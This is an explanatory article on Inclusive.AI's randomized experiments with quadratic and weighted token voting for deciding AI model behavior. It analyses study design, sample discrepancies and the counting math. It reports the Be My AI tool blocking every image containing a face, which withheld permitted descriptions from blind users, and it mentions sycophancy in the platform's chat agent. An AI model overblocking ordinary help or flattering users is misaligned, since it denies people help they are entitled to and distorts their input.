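# Quadratic and Ranked Voting in Inclusive.AI's Experiments on Deciding AI Behavior

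## What Inclusive.AI is and what it tested

Inclusive.AI is a research platform where members of the public discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote on changes to it. Tanusree Sharma, Yang Wang and colleagues began building it at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. Each participant receives voting tokens and divides them among the options on the ballot. In a series of randomized experiments, the team varied the number of tokens each person got and the rule for turning them into votes.

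Participants tended to rate quadratic voting with an equal budget as the fairest and most democratic combination. An equal budget gives everyone the same number of tokens, and under quadratic voting each further vote for an option takes more tokens than the last. These ratings reflect how the vote felt to participants. The researchers had also hoped that quadratic voting would protect minorities, since a small group could put more weight behind what matters most to it, but they did not measure whether it did. No participant voted under one-person-one-vote, in which each person casts a single equal vote for one option, so there is no baseline for judging whether minorities gained anything from quadratic voting.

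### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 from the company's nonprofit arm for teams that would design a democratic way of setting the rules AI systems follow. OpenAI used "democratic" to mean that a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and reach a decision by a transparent method. Applicants could choose from a list of questions about model behavior or write their own. The Illinois team chose the listed question of whether an image generator, given a vague prompt such as "a CEO" or "a nurse", should draw a varied range of people or much the same person each time.

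OpenAI said that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being, and that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them. It suggested participant satisfaction as one way to judge a method, so a study that compares voting rules by asking voters what they thought of them closely fits OpenAI's brief. OpenAI also told applicants that it would consider minority protection, specifically how well a proposal let small groups affect the issues they cared about most.

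OpenAI reported receiving nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries in its January 2024 review, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. The other winners included Rappler, a Philippine news site that ran focus groups online and in person, and Generative Social Choice, a team that used mathematics to pick out a few positions representing a wider range of opinion. According to OpenAI, Inclusive.AI recorded how strongly people felt by letting them spread tokens over many statements. OpenAI reported that the team found people perceived methods as more democratic and fair when they showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. In the same review, OpenAI announced its own "Collective Alignment" team, which would build a system for gathering public input and run pilots with the grantees' prototypes.

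### Whom the team wanted to hear from

Wang and Yun Huang, both then associate professors at Illinois, led the project, and Sharma, then a doctoral student, made it part of her dissertation. They had collaborators at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, in *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development*, reported that the grant was $110,000 and that the team meant to involve disabled people, people of color, teenagers, the elderly, and residents of the Global South, a loose term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Oceania, Latin America and the Caribbean. The experiments on image bias ended up with two groups of voters, one of people from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and one of blind people living in the United States.

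In *Inclusive.AI*, their report to OpenAI, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues argued that people with disabilities and other underserved groups often adopt AI tools early but face some of the highest risks when the tools go wrong. They borrowed a distinction between allocative harm, where a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, and representational harm, where it stereotypes or stigmatizes the group. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman and every CEO as a man causes representational harm. On the project's page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, the researchers added a practical reason for focusing on these communities: they had already worked closely with them.

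Sharma now teaches at Penn State. In *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, the university's press release on the latest paper, she objects that large companies steer AI from the top down. She says that when these companies survey users, the users never get to discuss the issue with one another. She describes the aim as balancing "the tension between majority rule and minority protection".

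Most of the world's people live in the Global South, so the term "minority" fits them only in the sense that they have little influence over the companies that build AI. Neither group was a minority within the experiments, since every voter in the Global South round came from the Global South and every voter in the blind users round was blind.

### The Be My Eyes case

The team's example of a decision that affects a minority comes from Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers who describe what the phone's camera shows. In 2023, Be My Eyes and OpenAI added Be My AI, in which a version of GPT-4 that can process images writes the description instead. By September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

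By then the tool had stopped describing faces for at least some of them. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, had used it to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom, but later found that it would no longer give him information about people's faces. OpenAI restricted these descriptions because the model could recognize some public figures, and Illinois and Europe require companies to get consent before using biometric data such as a faceprint. The company also worried about what the tool might say about a stranger's gender or mood.

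In September the app went from blurring faces to blocking every image with a face in it, according to David Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland, an organization for blind people. Some users had just heard their children described for the first time. On 18 September Be My Eyes sided with the users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company argued that without basic descriptions of faces, blind people struggle to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos, and stressed that the issue was describing faces, not identifying people. By Redmond's account, the descriptions came back about a day later.

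Sharma and colleagues overstate it when they write that the change came without user feedback. OpenAI reports in the system card that testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, and that it was designing safeguards to allow these without naming anyone. Blind users could complain, and complaining seems to have worked, but they had no part in making the rule. The example is still a good one because blind users had much more to lose than sighted people, who lose little when an app stops describing faces.

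The people in the photographs also matter, though. Redmond recalls that the app once gave him somebody's name without his asking. He leaves open whether a blind person's claim to an accurate description outweighs a stranger's wish not to have their face analyzed.

### Why a majority can override people who care more

Suppose 100 of the app's users and members of the wider public had voted on the matter, ten of them blind. The 90 sighted voters mildly preferred blurred faces, for privacy, and the ten blind voters badly wanted descriptions. Under one-person-one-vote, blurring would have won 90 to 10. The tally would have been the same if the sighted voters barely cared and the blind voters' daily lives depended on the result.

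A single equal vote records which outcome a person prefers, but not their intensity of preference, or how strongly they care. If each blind voter lost twenty times as much from blurring as each sighted voter gained, blurring would still win, even though the total loss (200) would be more than double the total gain (90).

Voting with tokens is meant to capture how much each voter cares. Someone who cares little about one question can save tokens for another, and someone who cares a great deal can spend more on it. The ten blind voters benefit only if the other ninety hold tokens back.

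Collective Dialogues, another of the ten teams in the same grant program, encountered something close to the invented case. In every session, it found a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong, no matter what, to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. OpenAI reported that majority voting produced outcomes this group strongly disagreed with.

Unlike the blind users, though, these objectors may only have held a strong opinion. OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that the restrictions would affect them more than anyone else. An affected minority, in the sense that matters for Be My Eyes, is a group of less than half the voters that a decision affects much more than the rest. Tokens show how much people are willing to spend, whatever their reason, so a token vote could amplify a minority that merely feels strongly as easily as an affected one. Sharma, Potter and colleagues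 (2026) acknowledge a related risk in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, which is that quadratic voting may overrepresent smaller groups relative to their share of the population.

### Where the tokens come from

Inclusive.AI took its voting mechanisms from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that makes decisions by voting with tokens and records the votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can secretly change. Members vote on one another's proposals, and programs called smart contracts apply the group's rules. DAOs commonly give each token one vote, so members gain influence as they acquire tokens, and a few large holders, known as whales, can end up deciding every vote.

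Inclusive.AI created tokens and gave them to participants for free, according to the experimental condition. In the image-bias experiment, participants signed in by email and saw a picture that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". A chatbot asked whether they would want it presented differently and asked for their reasons. They then joined a group discussion and voted on four options for updating the model, including leaving it unchanged. The votes went through Snapshot, a service that many DAOs use.

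This setup appealed to the researchers because it keeps a record that outsiders can inspect and nobody can alter afterwards, and because it has ready-made tools for rules other than one-person-one-vote. The comparison of voting rules does not depend on the setup, since a spreadsheet would produce the same results from the same votes.

### Four versions of the same vote

The team used the same 2×2 design throughout, first to study image bias and then in a later experiment on how a model should describe a presidential debate. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) ran the later experiment with people in the United States and reported it in *Aligning AI with Public Values*. The design crossed two voting rules with two token budgets, making four conditions. The platform randomly assigned each participant to only one condition and did not reveal which.

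| | Equal budget (everyone gets the same number of tokens) | 20/80 budget (a fifth of participants, called early adopters, get four fifths of the tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic voting** (each further vote for an option costs more) | All start level, and piling tokens onto one option brings diminishing returns | Early adopters hold most of the tokens, but the rule shrinks their advantage |
| **Weighted voting** (each token counts as one vote) | All have the same total weight and split it as they like | Early adopters hold most of the tokens and the full weight that goes with them |

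The team mostly calls the second rule "ranked voting" in the grant report and "weighted voting" in the debate study, and uses both names in the 2026 paper. Strictly, ranked voting means putting the options in order. Participants in Inclusive.AI instead split tokens among the options, and the researchers reported each option's share of the tokens, so "weighted" is the accurate word.

Crossing the voting rules with the budgets lets the researchers test whether each matters and whether the effect of one depends on the other. They cannot use this design to compare any of the four conditions with one-person-one-vote. Sharma and colleagues explain that they left out single-choice voting and other alternatives because extra conditions would have required many more participants, which is a fair reason in experiments of this size. Yet in both the debate study and the 2026 paper, they also write that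 quadratic voting gave marginalized voices significantly more impact than a one-person-one-vote system would have, although neither study had a condition that could support the comparison.

### Three publications, two experiments

The grant report is the earliest account. It is undated, but OpenAI's deadline for such reports was 20 October 2023. It covers the image-bias experiment, which had 183 participants, although OpenAI had asked for at least 500. The debate study followed as a preprint in October 2024. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) published it under the same title in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society on 15 October 2025. The third account appeared in *Scientific Reports* on 3 March 2026.

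The newest paper, by Sharma and colleagues, does not contain the newest votes. It returns to the image-bias experiment from the grant report. For the Global South round, both give the same average token shares and the same number of people in each condition. For the blind users round, the paper counts 75 participants where the grant report counted 81, which brings the total to 177. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences gives a different figure, 235, on the project's page. Only the debate study adds different voters and a different question, so the evidence for quadratic voting comes from two experiments, not three.

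The image bias numbers are the easiest to check because the 2026 paper links to research data on the Open Science Framework, an online archive. The debate paper links to a GitHub repository for the platform but has no statement on where to find its data.

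## Preparing the question, the options and the voters

Before voting began in Inclusive.AI's experiments, the researchers chose the example to discuss and the four options, and recruited the voters. These choices limit what any voting rule can do for a minority, because only the people recruited get tokens, and they can use them to show how strongly they feel only about the options on the ballot.

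### The starting example

Each participant began by answering yes, no or maybe to a question about one output from an AI model. In the image-bias experiment, participants saw DALL·E's picture of a nurse helping a CEO and were asked if they would want it presented differently. In the debate study, they got a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate with GPT-4's interpretation of it, and were asked if they found the interpretation useful.

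For the debate study, Sharma and colleagues first interviewed ten US journalists and media specialists, who helped them choose the clip. These experts found the model's summary factually accurate but flat, because it left out the conflict and personal attacks.

A single example makes an abstract issue easier to discuss, but it also narrows the issue. The example of the nurse and the CEO is about gender stereotypes, which have no special connection to blindness. Blind people have much more at stake in whether an AI system describes pictures to them accurately, as the Be My Eyes case showed, but that was not the topic. Sharma and colleagues do not explain in their account of the method how the blind participants learned what the picture showed.

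### The chat and the group discussion

An AI agent then chatted with each participant and asked follow-up questions to clarify vague answers. Participants could also ask it to explain the voting rule they were about to use. Next, they held a written discussion with others in the same experimental condition. Groups in the debate study's pilot had trouble getting started, so the researchers added suggested topics. The team also suggested topics in the image-bias experiment, based on a pilot with 56 people from the United States and the Global South.

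In the image-bias experiment, participants made scattered remarks to the AI agent but gave more considered answers and disagreed more when they talked with one another. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chats may have lacked conflict because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In the debate study, participants usually began their chats positively, whereas the group discussions opened with concern and argument.

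Group discussion could help a minority a lot if its members can explain to everyone else how a decision would harm them. But in these experiments, blind participants talked only with other blind participants. Many people in the image-bias experiment also said they had voted on their own preferences despite the discussion. Since every condition included a discussion, the experiments cannot show whether it changed anyone's vote.

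### The four options

| Image-bias experiment | Debate study |
|---|---|
| Use the current model as is | Keep the current model |
| Use additional user information | Provide more specific facts |
| Track and apply user preferences | Integrate a user feedback loop |
| Add specific flags or tags in the requests | Analyze speakers' emotions and sentiment |

The debate study explains more clearly where its options came from. The team's first list came from the research literature and included "context-aware adaptation" and "advanced modality integration technique", which would have meant little to most voters. After the pilot, the researchers replaced these two with options for more facts and an analysis of emotions. Sharma and colleagues refer to "20 pilot studies", which probably means 20 participants, since their appendix describes a single pilot. The new options matched what people in the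 main study later asked for. Some wanted the model to check the candidates' claims, and others complained that it had missed how heated the argument was.

The origin of the image options is less clear. Sharma and colleagues write that the options came from participants' chats and group discussions, but they mention the 56-person pilot only as the source of the discussion topics. The session took about an hour, so the team probably wrote the ballot beforehand from what people had said in the pilot. Both rounds used the same four options. The researchers describe the pilot participants only by where they came from, so blind people may have had no part in shaping the ballot they later voted on.

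The image ballot also fits its question poorly, because none of the options directly addresses whether DALL·E should vary the people it draws. Two of them would tailor pictures to the individual user. Another would add flags or tags to requests, but it doesn't specify which tags or who would add them. Voters who were happy with the stereotype could choose to leave the model alone, but those who wanted more varied pictures by default had to guess which of the other three options would produce them.

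Participants also raised wishes and concerns that did not become ballot options. Several wanted DALL·E to produce a set of images so they could pick one. One person from the Global South was bothered by how close the nurse stood to the CEO, and thought the picture would look more normal if the two did not touch. Others worried that too much tailoring would invade their privacy or narrow what they saw of other cultures.

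Sharma and colleagues write at one point in the grant report that everyone could make proposals, but in their discussion of limitations they explain that proposals in this round came only from the AI developer's side, and that the team itself played the developer. They planned to let participants write proposals later.

Fixed options can hurt a small group more than a bad counting rule can. In the invented vote on Be My Eyes, ten voters were blind and ninety were sighted. Suppose the ballot had offered only two options, blurring faces or blocking every image that contained one. The ten blind voters could have put all their tokens on blurring and won, but they still wouldn't have had any faces described. A third option, describing faces without naming anyone, would have given them most of what they wanted if someone had put it on the ballot.

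Open proposals would help, but the team envisions putting them through a "temperature check", an informal round of community input before the formal vote. A proposal that matters a lot to a few people and little to everyone else could fail at that stage, before anyone can spend tokens on it.

The options in both studies were also mostly compatible. A developer could add facts, collect feedback and analyze emotions all at once. Keeping the current model was the only option that ruled out the others. Voters were therefore setting priorities more than settling a conflict, and no group risked losing something it depended on, the way blind users lost the app's descriptions of faces.

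### Casting the vote

Participants did not need to know anything about blockchains. They signed in by email through a service called Web3Auth, which created a digital wallet for each of them. A wallet holds the cryptographic key its owner uses to sign messages. A smart contract then credited each wallet with voting tokens.

The team set up a separate space on Snapshot for each of the four conditions. Each space had its own copy of the proposal, and anyone holding tokens could vote there. Participants divided their tokens among the options and clicked "Cast Vote". Web3Auth then signed a message with the participant's key and sent it to Snapshot as the vote. Snapshot handles votes off the blockchain, which keeps costs low. In the debate study, the platform ran on a blockchain called Optimism, and voting stayed open for 48 hours.

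The signature shows which wallet cast a vote, so outsiders can check the count. However, a public record can also help a vote buyer confirm that the seller voted as agreed. The signature also doesn't prove that each wallet belongs to a different person.

### Recruiting the voters

For the image-bias experiment, the team recruited through its own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages. Participants had to be at least 18, use a generative AI tool, and either come from the Global South or have a visual impairment. Each received a $40 Amazon gift card for about an hour. For the debate study, the researchers used CloudResearch, an online service for finding study participants, and paid $30. These participants also had to be adults who used generative AI, and had to live in the United States.

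The platform assigns participants to the four conditions at random, which makes the conditions comparable but does not make the participants typical of the groups they came from. In the image-bias experiment, about 77% were under 35, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, and just over half used an AI assistant almost every day. Participants were recruited through contacts and Facebook, which gives little reason to expect them to match the demographic proportions of blind users and people from the Global South. Sharma and colleagues nonetheless describe their groups as "mini-publics", small bodies meant to stand in for a larger population, that reflect those proportions.

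The samples may also be biased toward people who favor AI. In its review of the grant program, OpenAI noted that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor digital access. People who don't use generative AI had no vote in either study, even if image generators stereotype them.

### How many people took part

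The 2026 paper's total of 177 participants is the easiest to confirm of the three published for the image-bias experiment. Sharma and colleagues list 26, 24, 27 and 25 people in the four conditions of the Global South round, totaling 102, and 20, 19, 18 and 18 in the blind users round, totaling 75. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests, which depend on the number of people, also match these totals.

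The researchers do not explain why the grant report's total of 183 includes six more blind participants. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences does not break down the total of 235 on its project page. Adding the 56 pilot participants to the other totals gives 239 or 233, so the pilot does not explain the difference either.

The grant report and the 2026 paper give the same demographic percentages to the second decimal place, even though the total number of participants changed, and the percentages fit neither total. Both give the share of participants aged 18 to 24 as 32.07%, which is 59 people out of 184. No whole number of people out of 183 or 177 produces that figure. The other percentages for age, gender and race also fit 184.

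Both publications also describe the participants as half from the Global South and half from the United States, although 102 of 177 is 58%. In the introduction to the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues call all 177 "US internet users", which contradicts the rest of the paper.

Fewer people seem to have answered the satisfaction questions. Most of the published percentages fit 138 respondents, which suggests that about a fifth to a quarter of participants skipped those questions. These discrepancies don't affect the token shares, since the counts behind them add up, but they do mean that the demographic profile describes a slightly different set of people from those whose votes the team analyzed.

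The debate study has no such problem. Its four conditions had 29, 30, 27 and 28 people, which makes the stated total of 114.

### Polling a minority by itself

Each round of the image-bias experiment included only one underserved group, and random assignment split that group into four separate votes. A blind participant therefore voted with at most 19 other people, all of them blind.

This is a reasonable way to find out what blind users want. They can talk without sighted people outnumbering them, and a developer could compare their answer with everyone else's. But with no sighted majority among the voters, the vote cannot show whether quadratic voting protects blind people. To test that, the team would have needed blind and sighted people in the same vote, on a matter such as face descriptions, where the blind voters had far more to lose.

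Women might count as an affected minority in the image-bias experiment. They made up about 39% of the participants, and a stereotype about nurses and CEOs arguably concerns them more than it does men. But Sharma and colleagues do not break the votes down by gender.

Republicans were a political minority among the voters in the debate study, at 22% compared with 51% for Democrats, but there is no evidence that changing how a model describes debates would affect them much more than anyone else.

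### What the votes changed

The votes were not binding, as OpenAI had said in its grant call, and the researchers could not change DALL·E or GPT-4 themselves. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the outcome.

In a DAO, a smart contract can carry out the winning proposal automatically. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this does not work when the vote concerns an AI model that runs outside the blockchain. Somebody at the company still has to decide what "use additional user information" means and build it. One remedy in the survey is to make developers put up a deposit, which they lose if they cannot prove that they trained the model as the voters decided. Researchers are still working out how to prove this. Inclusive.AI did not attempt this remedy and used the blockchain mainly for voting.

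Programmable Mutter's newsletter essay *There's a model for democratizing AI* criticizes OpenAI's grant call, arguing that democracy in the company's sense had less to do with making authoritative decisions than with "a thin patina of legitimacy". The criticism is fair when applied to the program's name. A minority that wins a vote nobody has to honor has gained only a hearing. Still, a binding result would have been hard to defend here, because twenty people found through the researchers' own contacts had no good claim to decide how DALL·E should work for everyone else.

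OpenAI does not appear to have acted on any of the results. In *Collective Alignment*, a recorded talk from April 2024, OpenAI product manager Teddy Lee said the company was incorporating some of the grant prototypes into its development and deployment processes. His presentation covered five of the ten projects, but not Inclusive.AI.

In their own accounts, neither OpenAI nor the researchers report that the votes changed any model. When Penn State publicized the 2026 paper, it still described using the platform in real systems as a proposal. Sharma and colleagues suggest adding a "Challenge this Response" button to products such as ChatGPT. Users could press it to flag an answer they found biased or harmful, discuss it with others and vote on improvements.

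### What OpenAI used instead

OpenAI later sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes a full round of the process.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt by preference and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted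 some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest.

This is strictly ranked voting, with no tokens or quadratic rule. A ranking shows which response a person prefers but not by how much. The written explanations could reveal strong feelings, but OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. A small group's intense objection could therefore have gone unnoticed.

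Like Inclusive.AI's organizers, OpenAI chose what people could respond to, and it acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. The process led to changes in the rules, whereas the Inclusive.AI votes apparently did not. But OpenAI made the final decision itself and did not check the final proposals with the people whose rankings had prompted them.

In the 2024 talk, Lee mentioned a way to protect minorities without tokens, which he credited to the Collective Dialogues team. A policy would have to reach a minimum level of support in every demographic group, as well as among participants overall. This could stop a majority from outvoting a group that objects, but only if the organizers count that group separately. Lee's examples were age, gender, geography and psychological traits, none of which would count blind users as a separate group. OpenAI did not describe using such a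 threshold in 2025.

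## Choosing the counting rule

The same opinions can produce different winners under different counting rules. Suppose ten people choose among three options, A, B and C, and each has 100 voting tokens. Four want only A and put all their tokens on it. The other six each put 60 tokens on B and 40 on C.

Assume for now that everyone votes honestly, so the tokens show how much each person likes each option.

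### Favorites and rankings

Under one-person-one-vote, the option with the most votes wins. B beats A by 6 to 4, and C gets no votes, although six people like it.

In ranked voting, people put the options in order, and organizers can count those rankings in several ways. *Voting types*, a guide from Snapshot, the voting service Inclusive.AI used, describes one called instant runoff. An option wins if it is the first choice on more than half of the ballots. Otherwise, the option with the fewest first choices drops out, and each of its ballots moves to that voter's next choice. This repeats until one option has more than half.

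In the example, B wins in the first round with six of the ten first choices. The transfers would matter if three of those six voters had ranked C first instead. A would then lead 4 to 3 to 3 and win under one-person-one-vote. Under instant runoff, B or C would drop out, and the other would beat A 6 to 4.

A Borda count instead gives points for each position. With m options, the option in position r on a ballot gets m − r points, so three options get 2, 1 and 0 points. A's supporters gave no tokens to B or C, so their second choices have to be assumed. If two of them rank B second and two rank C second, B wins with 14 points, and A and C get 8 each.

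A ranking gives more information than a single favorite, but it doesn't show how much a voter prefers one option to the next. Token ballots are meant to record this. *⿻ Voting*, a chapter of *Plurality*, a book co-written by an inventor of quadratic voting, links the limits of rankings to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule based on rankings alone can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. It also cites Amartya Sen's observation that the difficulty goes away once a rule takes account of how strong preferences are.

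### Tokens

Under weighted voting, each token counts as one vote. If the ten voters put x₁, x₂, … x₁₀ tokens on an option, its total is x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀. A gets 400, B gets 360 and C gets 240, so A wins.

Under quadratic voting, casting n votes for an option takes n² tokens. The first vote takes 1 token, the second takes 3 more, and the tenth takes 19 more. So x tokens give √x votes, and an option's total is √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀. B wins with 6 × √60 = 46.5 votes, ahead of A with 4 × √100 = 40 and C with 6 × √40 = 37.9.

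The two token rules differ only in how many tokens a given number of votes uses. Vocdoni's *Voting types*, a guide to another online voting system, treats them as one kind of ballot with an adjustable exponent, set to 1 for the linear rule and 2 for the quadratic rule. On Vocdoni's quadratic ballot, people enter votes and the system deducts the square of each entry in tokens, so a ballot of 1, 0, 3 and 2 votes uses 1 + 0 + 9 + 4 = 14 tokens. Inclusive.AI's participants entered tokens instead of votes.

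| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-person-one-vote | 4 | 6 | 0 | B |
| Instant runoff (first round) | 4 | 6 | 0 | B |
| Borda count | 8 | 14 | 8 | B |
| Weighted voting | 400 | 360 | 240 | A |
| Quadratic voting | 40 | 46.5 | 37.9 | B |

The minority wins only under weighted voting, which is the opposite of what Inclusive.AI's team expected. In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues write that weighted voting often works against strongly held minority views.

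### How Snapshot reports a quadratic vote

Snapshot adds a step to the formula above. It sums the square roots for each option, squares each sum, and converts the squares into percentages.

In its own example, Alice puts 9 tokens on A, Bob puts 4 on B, and Maria and John each put 1 on B. A has √9 = 3 votes and B has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Squaring these totals gives 9 and 16, so Snapshot reports 36% for A and 64% for B. Without squaring, the shares would be 43% and 57%.

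The extra squaring step widens the gaps but cannot change the winner, because a larger positive number always has a larger square. In the ten-voter example, B has 37.4% of the quadratic votes, A has 32.1% and C has 30.5%. After squaring, their shares are 41.5%, 30.8% and 27.7%.

Snapshot says its method draws on quadratic funding, a way of sharing out public money among projects. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, give the formula: a public funder matches the donations to a project according to (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where each c is one person's donation. Squaring makes sense there because it turns the sum of roots back into an amount of money. A vote with one winner shares out no money, so squaring affects only how decisive the result looks, unless an option must reach a certain percentage to pass. With a 40% threshold, B would fail on its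 share of the votes but pass on Snapshot's figure. In the debate study, Sharma and colleagues mention that a Snapshot space can set such thresholds, but do not give any that they used.

Squaring also makes a losing minority look smaller than it is. The invented vote on Be My Eyes has 90 sighted voters and ten blind ones. If everyone put 100 tokens on their favorite, blurring would get 90% of the quadratic votes, but Snapshot would report 98.8%.

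Finally, Snapshot multiplies the percentages by the total number of tokens. The ten-voter result would appear as about 415 tokens for B and 308 for A, although voters put 360 on B and 400 on A. The actual allocation appears only in the individual ballots.

### What the "ranked" arm was

Strong evidence indicates that Inclusive.AI's "ranked" arm used weighted voting. In the method section of the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues say they chose weighted voting, in which people "spread their voting power across any number of choices". Snapshot defines weighted voting in the same words and lists ranked choice as a separate ballot type. The debate study also calls the arm weighted voting in its text, although its results table labels it "Ranked".

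The grant report describes the rule least clearly. Sharma and colleagues first call it "weighted ranking" and then "a simple preferential vote (ranking)", which they say countries use in elections. That description fits true ranked voting better, but all three publications report the votes only as token shares, with no first choices, elimination rounds or points for position.

These shares cannot have come from converted rankings, either. In a Borda count with four options, a first choice gets 3 of the 6 points on a ballot, so no option can get more than half of anyone's points. In the debate study's weighted arm with the 20/80 budget, the option to provide more specific facts got an average of 40% of each person's tokens, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. If nobody could go above 50%, the standard deviation could be at most about 20 points, so some participants must have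 put more than half of their tokens on that option.

The experiments compare two ways of counting tokens that voters divide among options. They don't show whether quadratic voting is better or worse than instant runoff or a Borda count, so citing them as a test of "ranked voting" misinterprets the label.

Readers also can't work out a ranked result from the published averages. Individual ballots would help, since a person who splits tokens 40, 30, 20 and 10 has revealed an order, but ballots could contain ties. The paper explains its tables with a split of 20, 20, 30 and 30, which leaves two ties.

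The word "ranked" would have been ambiguous even if participants had ranked the options. Snapshot uses it for instant runoff, while Vocdoni scores options by their positions on the ballots, much like a Borda count. Linux Foundation's *Voting feature* describes a third method, in which an option wins if it beats every other one head to head, and instant runoff decides the result if no option does. Organizers of a ranked vote need to say how the ballots will be counted.

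### Why the square root hurts a concentrated minority

In the ten-voter example, everyone has 100 tokens, but some get more votes than others. Each of A's supporters gets 10 votes. Each of the other six gets 7.7 votes for B and 6.3 for C, or 14.1 altogether. An A supporter uses 19 tokens for the tenth vote, while a B supporter uses only one for a first vote for C.

Quadratic voting helps B because its supporters lose fewer votes when they divide their tokens, not because of the additional votes for C. By putting 60 tokens on B rather than 100, they give up 40% of their weight under weighted voting but only 23% of their votes under quadratic voting. A majority that divides its support therefore loses less ground to a united minority under quadratic voting.

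If the six all divide their tokens between B and C in the same way, A cannot win this quadratic vote. One of the two options then gets at least 50 tokens from each of them, which comes to at least 42.4 votes against A's 40. Under weighted voting, A wins unless the six each put at least 67 tokens on the same option.

The same thing happens on a ballot with four options, like those in Inclusive.AI's experiments. Suppose a minority puts all its tokens on one option and everyone else spreads their tokens evenly over the other three. The minority wins with more than 25% of the voters under weighted voting, but needs about 37% under quadratic voting.

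Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for expecting quadratic voting to help, and neither applies well to a single ballot where everyone has the same budget. The first is that underserved groups may have few tokens. Under quadratic voting, 4 tokens give 2 votes instead of 4, so large holders lose some of their advantage and the number of voters counts for more. This helps people with few tokens, but when everyone has the same number, it favors the larger group.

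The other reason is that people can cast extra votes on the issues they care about most. That works when voters divide one budget of credits among different questions, as in *Quadratic Voting*, a guide from RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes the method. Inclusive.AI gave each group a single question, so participants had no later vote to save credits for. The sighted voters in the Be My Eyes example would have had no reason to hold back, even if they cared little about the question.

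### When the minority's option wins

Quadratic voting can still overturn a majority on a single ballot. Suppose the six put 70 tokens on B and the other 30 on A instead of C. A now gets 40 votes from its own supporters and 6 × √30 = 32.9 from B's, or 72.9 in total. B gets 6 × √70 = 50.2. A wins, although B would win 6 to 4 under one-person-one-vote.

A needs the majority's votes to win, since its own supporters' 40 votes would not have been enough. Weighted voting also elects A, by 580 to 420. Both rules let people show that they find a second option acceptable, so an option that a minority loves and the majority accepts can beat the majority's favorite. The square root helps A a little, because a B supporter's 30 tokens on A become 5.5 votes, while the 70 tokens on B become 8.4.

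This is the best case for token voting on a single ballot, and it depends on people with mild preferences dividing their tokens to reflect them. In the Be My Eyes example, the ten blind voters put all their tokens on descriptions. To win, they would also need each of the 90 sighted voters to put at least 43 of their 100 tokens on descriptions under quadratic voting, or at least 45 under weighted voting. The choice between the two token rules would therefore make very little difference, since under either one the sighted voters would have to be almost indifferent and vote that way.

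### Buying votes and weighting holdings

People also use the name "quadratic voting" for a different rule, which Ballandies and colleagues call square-root voting. Under quadratic voting, a person spends tokens on each option separately, and their votes for an option equal the square root of the tokens they spent on it. Under square-root voting, the system takes the square root once, of all the tokens a person holds, to set their voting power for the decision.

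Under square-root voting, each of the ten voters has a voting power of 10, the square root of their 100 tokens. The six who divide their support 60 to 40 each give 6 votes to B and 4 to C. The totals are 40 for A, 36 for B and 24 for C, so A wins, as it does under weighted voting. When everyone holds the same number of tokens, square-root voting only divides each weighted-voting total by the same number.

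Square-root voting differs from weighted voting when holdings are unequal. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 times the weight of someone with 100 tokens under weighted voting, but only 10 times under square-root voting. Ballandies and colleagues note that organizations generally use square-root voting for yes-or-no decisions. On these decisions, it gives the same result as quadratic voting as long as everyone puts all their tokens on one side.

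The idea goes back to the statistician Lionel Penrose, who argued in 1946 that doubling a party's votes typically more than doubles its power. Independent voters partly cancel one another out, so according to Plurality, 10,000 of them have only as much influence as a single bloc of 100 votes. Giving each bloc votes equal to the square root of its size corrects for this. The correction is exact only if all members of a bloc vote the same way and the blocs vote independently, which real groups rarely do.

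On Snapshot, organizers choose a "voting strategy," which determines how much power each person has, and separately a "voting type," which determines how people can use that power and how the system counts the result. Gitcoin, a platform that funds public goods, reports on its *quadratic voting* page that DAOs on Snapshot commonly approximate quadratic voting by taking the square root of holdings. So a DAO that says it uses quadratic voting may mean either the rule itself or this approximation.

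The word "buying" also needs care. In the strategy game Civilization VI, which Plurality uses as an illustration, players buy extra votes in a world congress with "diplomatic favor". The first extra vote costs 10 favor, the second costs 20, and so on. Players can keep unspent favor or use it for something else, so they give something up with each vote they buy.

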